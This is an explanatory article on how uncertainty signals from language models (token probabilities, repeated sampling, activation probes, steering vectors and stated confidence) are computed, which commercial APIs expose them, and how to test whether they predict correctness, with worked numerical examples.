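# Using a language model's own uncertainty to guide truthful answers and accurate reasoning

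## What an uncertainty signal is and what it might be used for

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. As it does so, it computes many numbers that the user never sees, some of which can help predict whether its answer is right. An *uncertainty signal* is any quantity computed from a model's probabilities, repeated answers, internal activity or statements about itself to indicate how likely it is to be wrong. A system can attach this signal to a finished answer as a warning, or use it to decide what to do next, such as searching the web, trying again or declining to respond. Research on the second use is recent, and its results are mixed.

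### Probabilities, activations, probes and steering vectors

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a question and whatever it has written so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A decoding procedure selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is therefore a product, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write in this form:

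p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will produce "Canberra" every time, so the output doesn't show the reader that the model was uncertain. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so about three runs in ten will produce "Sydney".

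The model computes these probabilities by passing the input through a series of layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds an update to that list. The numbers at a given layer are called *activations*. Llama-3.1-8B, whose parameters Meta has made available for download, has 32 layers with 4,096 activations per token at each. The model computes its output probabilities from the last layer's activations, so the activations hold at least as much information as the output. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a maths question. The sampled answers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, agreed on a wrong result, but its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

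Researchers read such information by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input. They collect many answers, label each as right or wrong, and fit the formula p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations, w contains a learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe does not change the model.

A *steering vector* is a direction v, a list of numbers as long as h, used to change the model's computation. Researchers add a multiple of it during generation, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change and a negative α reverses its direction. A common way to find v is to subtract one average activation from another. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B over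 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They scaled the difference to 3% of the size of the activations.

### What uncertainty is, and what resembles it

Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which one can measure without knowing the right answer. They define confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct, which can prove wrong when the answer is checked against a reference. Much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably.

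Missing knowledge is one cause of spread, but either can occur without the other. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) treats certainty and knowledge as separate axes. A model may answer a question correctly whenever the prompt is direct, but give a hesitant wrong answer when the prompt changes. It may also lack the fact and put a high probability on something false.

Spread can also come from the question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes a question about how many levels a game has, which has two valid answers: 256, counting all levels, and 21, counting only those before the difficulty stops rising. A model that divides its probability between them has made no mistake. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, as distinct from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and would shrink with more data. The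 same study found that the usual measures do not separate the two, even in combination. Training on one also does not carry over reliably to the other. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), probes trained to recognise ambiguous questions were often markedly worse than ordinary probes at recognising unconfident answers.

Finally, the same answer can be worded in several ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A measure that compares exact strings would count these as different answers, so they group sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

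### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A language model can state a wrong answer confidently even when it is uncertain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examine arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which have no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that a model will get at least about 20% of such facts wrong after its first stage of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. None of the answers expressed doubt, but the differences between them revealed the model's uncertainty.

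Errors in the training text are harder to catch because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it on every run. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not suit these consistent errors.

Later stages of training can make the problem worse. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". They also reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the model's probabilities match its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training that favours outputs with a high reward) and less closely afterwards.

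A model can still give a wrong answer with high certainty when it is able to produce the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that such errors recur across models and datasets. *HACK* tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia and search questions, and found that these high-certainty errors made up between 9% and 43% of the errors that occurred despite knowledge. A second model may help detect them. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, in the 5% of cases where a model's own answers showed the least uncertainty, disagreement between models was still higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

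### Calibration and AUROC

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

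A signal can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right and gives every answer 70% confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but all 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is (21 × ½) / 21 = 0.5. The signal therefore can't help anyone decide which answers to check. If the model instead gives each right answer 99% and each wrong one 98%, the AUROC is 1, and a cut-off between the two values would remove every error. But the calibration is poor, because the model is 98% confident in answers that are all wrong.

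A rule such as "answer only when at least 90% sure" therefore needs good calibration, but a rule that only ranks answers does not. Calibration is also easier to fix than ranking, because rescaling the scores can improve calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged if the scores stay in the same order.

Published AUROC values vary a good deal. Kumaran and colleagues obtained 0.90 from the answer probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues obtained an average of 0.790 when they grouped answers by meaning and 0.691 when they did not, across 30 combinations of task and open-weight model.

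### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often say that a model "knows when it is unsure" and that this makes it more reliable. This combines three claims: that a signal predicts correctness, that the model itself acts on the signal, and that using the signal improves results. A high AUROC supports only the first.

Kumaran and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that models act on their confidence. They measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other predictors they tested. They then steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 separate questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high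 confidence. However, they chose the trials for their steering vector by the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so the vector may partly represent readiness to abstain as well as confidence. Steering changed how often the model abstained but did not make it more accurate. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on those questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

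A model can also respond to inserted doubt even when its own stated confidence barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters state their confidence after each step of a maths solution. At the step with the first error, average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%, and the AUROC for telling bad steps from good ones was between 0.500 and 0.561. Yet when Theron inserted a confidence of 10% at the faulty step, the models corrected themselves 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the inserted value was 95%. Inserting 10% after a correct step lowered the rate of solved problems by up to 22.8 points.

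A signal can predict correctness and still bring no improvement. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A signal flags 30 of the answers as doubtful, of which 20 are wrong and 10 are right. The signal is a useful predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.76, because only a third of the flagged answers are correct, compared with 60 of the other 70. The system then has the model reconsider each flagged answer, which takes 30 extra runs. This corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 5 of the 10 right ones, so the total drops from 70 to 69. If the system used the same signal to withhold the flagged answers instead, 86% of the remaining 70 answers would be right.

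In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right but sometimes missed after long reasoning. A probe could distinguish these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the larger group. Liu then tried 29 configurations of steering with fixed vectors on 1,273 questions, and none gave a reliable improvement. A probe for correctness was still somewhat useful for deciding when to abstain, with an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions, higher than five simpler uncertainty measures.

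This does not rule out steering in general. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that adjusting the steering as uncertainty changes during generation consistently improved reasoning accuracy, including on models with only 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the same comparison, two methods that steer in directions computed in advance sometimes lowered accuracy.

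### From passive metric to active signal

Much of the current work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers showed a model its own proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to the label "True". They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would get a question right. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia, but a model trained only on trivia reached just 0.624 on school maths problems. The predictions probably partly reflected how difficult a question was in general. On questions that only one of two models answered correctly, each model scored the ones it got right only five to seven points higher than the ones the other got right.

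Researchers have also looked for truth and correctness in a model's activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) cites 2023 work by Burns and colleagues and by Azaria and Mitchell, and cautions that a probe that predicts uncertainty does not measure correctness. In 2024, a *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues introduced a wide audience to measuring how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning.

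*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that act on such signals. It describes a shift from scoring finished outputs towards using signals to intervene while the model is still generating. The survey contains no large comparative experiments, so it shows a trend in research but not how well the methods work. It also points out that existing benchmarks mostly assess "estimation fidelity", meaning whether a signal detects errors, and seldom assess "control utility", the gain from acting on it.

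A system can sample several answers and use an uncertainty signal to give the more confident ones more weight in a vote. Within a single line of reasoning, it can return to an earlier step when uncertainty rises, use more computation on the hard parts, or stop once the answer seems settled. An agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) can search for information only when its own knowledge looks insufficient. A model can also ask the user what they meant when a question is ambiguous, and hedge or decline when the risk of error is too high. Researchers can try to use the signal to push a model's activations towards a correct answer. In training, developers can use uncertainty to select examples, to divide long solutions into steps for grading, or as a reward. Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that rewarding a badly calibrated model for its confidence can reinforce its errors.

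## How to read the signal

The four sources of uncertainty signals differ in the access they require, in cost and in how early they become available.

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost | Earliest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens, or of the whole vocabulary for exact entropy | Almost none | At every token, as the model writes |
| Repeated answers | Text only | One full run per extra answer, plus a way to group the answers | After the last answer |
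| Activations | The model's weights | Usually a labelled training set, then one small calculation | Once the model has read the question |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or a second run | Usually with the answer or just after it |

### Next-token probabilities

At each position a model gives every token j in its vocabulary a probability p(j). *Token entropy* measures how widely the model spreads that probability:

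H = −Σ p(j) log p(j)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and its maximum is log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use *token confidence*, the negative average log-probability of the k most likely tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(j), summed over the top k tokens

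This measure generally rises as probability becomes more concentrated, even though the minus sign makes it look like a measure of surprise. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others in the top k must have very small probabilities. Their logarithms are large and negative, and the minus sign makes them positive.

*Self-certainty* compares the model's distribution with a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, define it as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution U to the model's distribution p, averaged over all positions in the answer. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. At a single position it works out as

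KL(U‖p) = Σ (1/V) log[(1/V) / p(j)] = −(1/V) Σ log p(j) − log V

The first term on the right is token confidence with k equal to V, so over the whole vocabulary, token confidence = self-certainty + log V. Because log V is constant for a given model (about 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens), the two measures rank answers identically. They may rank answers differently when k is smaller. Fu and colleagues use a smaller k but also call their average "self-certainty", so figures published under that name are not always comparable.

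Entropy makes the same comparison in the other direction, since H = log V − KL(p‖U). It weights each token by the model's probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, and nearly all tokens in a large vocabulary are very unlikely.

The simplest measure is the *top-two gap*, the probability of the likeliest token minus that of the runner-up. A vocabulary of just four tokens shows how the measures can disagree:

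| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Token confidence (k = 4) | Self-certainty | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 1.82 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 2.66 | 1.27 | 0 |

For the middle row, entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × (0.1 × 2.303) = 0.94, and token confidence is (0.357 + 3 × 2.303) / 4 = 1.82. By both measures, the last row is more certain than the middle one, even though its top two tokens tie. This is because they reflect how few options remain plausible, while the gap reflects whether one option leads. A tie between "big" and "large" is harmless, but with a tie between "Canberra" and "Sydney", sampling will pick the wrong city about half the time. All of these formulas give the same values in both cases.

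Token confidence also depends heavily on the probabilities of unlikely tokens. If the two small probabilities in the last row fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the most likely tokens stay tied, token confidence rises from 2.66 to 4.95, while entropy only falls from 0.79 to 0.70. The choice of k can also change which row scores higher. With k = 2, the ranking of the last two rows reverses, and token confidence is 1.33 for the middle row and 0.71 for the last.

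Researchers disagree about how answer length affects these measures. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that self-certainty is less biased towards long answers than entropy is. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that self-certainty depended more on length than entropy did in three reasoning models. When they compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC of self-certainty fell by 0.044 and that of average entropy by 0.015.

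### Combining token scores over a long chain

A reasoning chain can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a system usually needs one score for all of them. The probability of the exact text is a poor choice because it shrinks as the text gets longer. For example, if a hundred tokens each have a probability of 0.9, their product is about 0.00003. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this automatic effect of length. Systems can also average entropy or token confidence.

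An average can hide a short breakdown. Suppose token confidence is 10 throughout a 20,000-token chain, except for a 1,000-token passage in the middle where it falls to 4. The mean is 9.7, barely below the 10 of a chain with no weak passage.

Fu and colleagues therefore also average confidence over a sliding window of, say, 2,048 tokens and take the lowest value. In the example, the lowest window contains the whole weak passage and 1,048 ordinary tokens, so it scores about 7.1. A window of 1,024 tokens would score about 4.1, so the result depends partly on how closely the window's length matches the weak passage's. The minimum also doesn't show how often confidence fell or what happened next. A chain in which the model finds and corrects a mistake can get the same score as one that never recovers. Averaging the lowest 10% of windows makes the score depend less on a single dip, but still doesn't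 show whether the chain recovered.

*Tail confidence* is the average over the last part of the chain, for instance the final 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues chose it because reasoning often gets worse towards the end of a long chain and the last steps determine the answer. In the example it is 10, because the weak passage came earlier. It would also be high if the model made an early mistake and then continued confidently from the wrong number.

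The mean and tail confidence can be calculated only once the chain is complete. The lowest window confidence so far can only fall, so a system can stop a chain as soon as that score drops below a threshold. On 30 competition problems, Fu and colleagues found that tail confidence and the lowest 10% of windows separated right chains from wrong ones better than the mean did. When they used the scores to choose answers, though, neither worked best for every model.

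### Repeated answers

Sampling several answers to the same question shows how much the final answer varies, regardless of what happened at individual tokens. The simplest measure is *agreement*, the share of samples that give the most common answer. If six of ten samples give the same answer, agreement is 0.6, regardless of how the other four are distributed.

Entropy takes the rest into account. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, sample five answers at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), extract the final answer from each, and calculate

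U = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a. This needs only the text, so they could apply it to commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their program for extracting answers treats "26" and "26.00" as the same number, since a difference in format would otherwise look like uncertainty.

Free-text answers need to be compared by meaning. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy over groups of sampled answers that mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and they use a second language model to judge this. They can estimate a group's probability by adding up the probabilities of its answers, or by counting its answers, which doesn't require token probabilities.

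Suppose that ten samples answer the question about Australia's capital as follows:

| Meaning | Wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "It's Sydney" (1) | 3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 1 |

By counting, the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

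Treating each of the six wordings as a different answer would give an entropy of 1.70 nats, almost half of it from phrasing. Agreement is 0.6 whatever the four other answers are, but semantic entropy would have been 0.67 if they had all been "Sydney" and 1.23 if they had named four different cities.

When answers are numbers or letters, grouping by meaning adds little. Arana and colleagues grouped structured answers by exact match after standardising the format, which made semantic entropy almost the same calculation as their own measure. Grouping by meaning takes more computation and is worthwhile mainly for answers in sentences.

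A small sample measures entropy only coarsely. Five answers can divide into groups in seven ways, from complete agreement to five different answers, so entropy can take only seven values, and the lowest above zero is 0.50. Entropy can also be zero by chance. A model that would give its main answer 80% of the time will give it in all five samples about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). This falls to 11% with ten samples and about 1% with twenty.

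Longer answers often mix reliable and unreliable statements. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) divides a response into separate assertions, generates 20 more responses to the same question, and uses another model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each new response supports each assertion. A response scores 0 if it supports the assertion, 0.5 if the case is unclear and 1 if it does not support it. Confidence in the assertion is 1 minus the average score. If 14 responses support a date of birth, four are unclear and two do not support it, confidence in the date is 1 − (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 20 = 0.8. This method shows which assertions are doubtful, but it requires 20 extra responses and a judgement of each one against each assertion.

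### Activations

Repeated sampling requires several complete answers, while a probe can produce a score from a single run. The probe can even do this before the first word of the answer, because the model has already processed the question by then.

To train a correctness probe, p = σ(w · h + b), researchers take the activations h from one layer at one position, such as the last token of the question or of the answer, and set y to 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust w and b to minimise the average of

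−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to right answers and low ones to wrong answers. If the probe gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5.

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so with only a few hundred training examples it can fit the labels perfectly using coincidental patterns. To reduce this risk, researchers usually penalise large weights, choose the layer and position using one set of questions, and test the probe on another. Even then, the probe may partly reflect how difficult a topic is.

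A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy, an approach that Braun and colleagues credit to Kossen and colleagues (2024). For each training question, researchers sample several answers, calculate their semantic entropy and label it high or low. They then train the probe to predict that label from the model's activations in a single run. This method requires repeated sampling only during training and doesn't need correct answers, but like semantic entropy, the probe misses mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

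Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into many separate *features*, instead of training a classifier for one purpose. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero, and then reconstructs the original from it. Each entry in the longer list is a feature, and many respond to something recognisable. To find features connected with knowledge, researchers look for ones that are active on names the model can answer questions about and inactive on names it cannot, or the reverse. Ferrando and colleagues found such features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 in 2024. Researchers can read these features as soon as the model has processed the name. But a model that recognises a footballer's name may still get the player's date of birth wrong, so these features are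 at best an indirect sign that a particular answer will be right.

### U-Space: locating where uncertainty arises

A single score for an answer doesn't show which step was doubtful, or why. Braun and colleagues addressed both in October 2026 with a method that needs no labelled answers or repeated sampling. It sorts uncertainty into ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

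For each category they start with a list of words that express uncertainty and another of words that express the corresponding certainty. They then look for a direction in the model's activations for every word. For this they use the J-lens, a 2026 method by Gurnee and colleagues that estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer will, on average, change those at the last layer. A matrix J̄ holds these average effects. Working backwards through it from the output score of a word a gives the direction

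g = (W diag(γ) J̄)ᵀ e

where e picks out the word a, W is the matrix that turns last-layer activations into token scores, and γ contains a fixed scaling factor for each activation. Adding g to the activations should make the word more likely. Braun and colleagues average the directions of the uncertain words in a category, subtract the average for the certain words, and adjust the four results until they are at right angles to one another. These four directions define the *U-Space*.

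To read a token, they measure how far its activations point along each direction. This gives four numbers, which they rescale to a fixed overall size and pass through the function log(1 + eˣ). The function turns negative values into small positive ones, so a strong negative reading in one category cannot cancel a positive reading in another. The length of the resulting list of four numbers is A. The score for the whole chain is

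S = A × H̄

where H̄ is the average token entropy over the chain, and A comes from the marker at which the model stops reasoning and begins its answer. Because of the rescaling, A always lies between about 0.6 and 2.6, so it can change the score by a factor of about four at most.

They tested the score on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, using 1,000 questions from each of four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Its average AUROC was 0.711. The best existing method they tested, which needs five extra passes through the model, reached 0.696, and average entropy alone reached 0.673. Counting tokens reached 0.686, because wrong answers tend to be longer. When they compared only answers of similar length, token count fell to 0.524, close to chance, while the new score fell by only 0.018. The activation part helped most on Magistral Small, where it reached 0.676 by itself in this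 length-matched comparison, against 0.626 for average entropy.

These figures show that S ranks answers somewhat better than its rivals, but they don't test whether a token labelled "ambiguity" really marks an ambiguous point. As evidence for the labels, Braun and colleagues offer examples and steering experiments. When Qwen3.5 answered a question about whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia, the tokens saying that Shakespeare never specifies his handedness registered as incompleteness, and those contrasting his love with his cruelty registered as conflicting evidence. In the steering experiments, adding the category directions to the activations could make a model hesitate even on simple questions. The four category shares always add up to 100%, even for a token with almost no uncertainty, so they don't indicate how much uncertainty there is.

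### Stated confidence

A user can also ask a model how sure it is. The model may give a percentage with its answer, or judge the answer in a second run. Kadavath and colleagues used the second approach and measured the probability of the label "True". This requires access to one token's probability, while a percentage can be read from the text. Braun and colleagues note that stated percentages are often overconfident, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that they cluster in a narrow range, which makes it hard to rank answers by them.

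Many answers contain no number, but their wording still conveys confidence. "Born in 1961" sounds surer than "possibly born in 1961". Liu and colleagues test whether the wording of a response matches the model's consistency over repeated responses:

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Here N is the number of assertions in the response. Decisiveness is how sure each assertion sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and confidence is the share of the 20 additional responses that support it. Suppose a response makes two assertions, with decisiveness scores of 1.0 and 0.6 and confidence scores of 1.0 and 0.9. The average difference is 0.15, so F is 0.85. The second assertion sounded less certain than the model's consistency warranted.

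Across 16 models and ten datasets, Liu and colleagues found that wording matched consistency poorly when the prompt did not mention uncertainty, and only slightly better when the prompt asked the model in general terms to express it. More elaborate prompts that told the model to reflect on its confidence improved the match by up to 61%. Stated confidence is therefore a separate signal, and the prompt can change it. The measurement is imprecise because Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged decisiveness, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67. F also does not measure accuracy, so a model that flatly states the same wrong date in every response gets a perfect score.

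### Which commercial models expose token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute every signal described above. Users of commercial models depend on what the provider returns, and several leading models return no token probabilities.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability options from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow that setting, so their probabilities are unavailable. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it, but developers have to choose between the model's built-in reasoning and its probabilities. Developers therefore cannot compute window or tail scores over the built-in reasoning of any of these five models.

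Even where OpenAI supports the feature, its *Create chat completion* returns at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. That is enough to calculate the top-two gap, and token confidence with a k of up to 20, but only enough to estimate entropy. If the top 20 tokens hold 98% of the probability and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, the missing 2% adds between 0.08 and 0.32 nats to the entropy. Self-certainty can't be calculated exactly because it depends mostly on the missing tokens.

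The feature has also been unreliable. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 could get the chosen token's probability, but on several of the models, requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error. One user later found that such requests now worked on GPT-5.4 but still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. With only the chosen token's probability, a developer can compute an average log-probability, but not entropy or the gap between the top two tokens.

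Google has withdrawn probabilities from its Gemini 3.X models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had started to fail, with a message that the models did not support them. In summer 2026 J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return probabilities. The feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September 2026 Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users. The forum reply predates the October release of Gemini 4 Argon and covers only the 3.X models.

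Anthropic does not appear to offer token probabilities for Claude. Its *Messages* reference lists no request option for them.

Many users of the most capable commercial models are therefore left with repeated answers and stated confidence. Developers can still ask the same question ten times, but the provider now largely determines how random the answers are. OpenAI tells developers in its GPT-6 guide to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and Google deprecated temperature and two related settings in July 2026. A threshold chosen for one version of a model, such as "search the web if semantic entropy exceeds 0.5", may therefore need resetting for the next.

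## How to check that the signal predicts correctness

An uncertainty signal that works for one model and subject may fail for another, so users need to check it on the kind of answers they care about. The check has five steps: marking a sample of answers as right or wrong, splitting the sample by question into training and test parts, computing the signal's AUROC, comparing it with the AUROC of simple predictors such as answer length, and repeating the test on new subjects and models. Shortcuts in these steps usually make the signal look better than it is.

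### Marking the answers

A program can mark numbers and multiple-choice letters reliably, but answers in sentences are harder to mark. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted an answer as right if it scored above a threshold such as 0.3. This penalises long answers. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model gives a correct ten-word sentence, only one word matches, so the answer scores 0.18 and counts as wrong.

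Marking errors do limited harm if they are unrelated to the signal. Suppose half the answers are right, the signal's true AUROC is 0.80, and the marking method gets a random 10% of labels wrong. The measured AUROC falls to 0.74. But errors related to the signal can give a useless signal a high AUROC. Suppose there are 50 short and 50 long answers, half of each group is right, and the signal depends only on length, scoring short answers higher. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the marking method marks short answers correctly but rejects every long one, it accepts 25 short answers and rejects 25 short and 50 long ones. The measured AUROC is then (25 × ½ + 50) / 75 = 0.83.

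Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that any bias shared by the signal and the marking method distorts the AUROC in this way. They tested eight uncertainty measures with seven marking methods, on four datasets and four models. Changing only the marking method changed which measure came out best. Answer length alone did well when they marked by word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model marked the answers. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with them most closely.

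*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how large the distortion can be. For Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure based on the average log-probability of the tokens, fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama-3.1-8B, each measure's average AUROC over three datasets hardly changed, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct old results.

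Using a language model to judge whether answers are correct can introduce bias. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model supplies both the uncertainty signal and the correctness labels, the errors in the two may coincide. They recommend checking any judge against human graders before using it.

### Splitting by question

If a sample contains several answers to each question, all the answers to the same question need to go into the same part of the data. Otherwise a probe can learn to recognise a question during training and score the test answers to it by how often the model got it right in the training data.

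Thirty answers to each of 100 questions provide much less evidence than answers to 3,000 different questions. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because resampling individual answers would make the intervals too narrow.

### Easy questions and right answers

Most samples mix easy and hard questions, and a signal can get a high AUROC merely by telling these apart. Suppose a model answers two questions five times each. It gets the easy one right four times and the hard one right once. Two signals score the answers as follows:

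| Signal | Easy, right (4) | Easy, wrong (1) | Hard, right (1) | Hard, wrong (4) | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Signal A is perfectly calibrated, since its score for each question equals the model's accuracy on it. Of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it ranks 16 correctly, ties on 8 and ranks one incorrectly, so its pooled AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. But it doesn't help choose among the five answers to either question. Using signal B to choose gives a right answer to both questions, although its pooled AUROC is worse than chance because it scores the hard question higher overall. For deciding which question to pass to a human expert, A would lead to the correct choice and B would not.

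Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example it is 8/25, or 0.32, but it shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that about 99% of the pairs in their data came from different questions. One signal ranked 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs correctly, and its pooled AUROC was 0.799. A study that collects only one answer per question has a λ of 0, so it cannot measure within-question discrimination.

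In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) introduced within-question discrimination, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question in which the right answer has the higher confidence score. They sampled 30 answers per question from nine open-weight models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of maths, knowledge and reasoning. They also computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

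| Confidence score | Calibration error after rescaling | Within-question discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Average token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| Probability of the token "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% |

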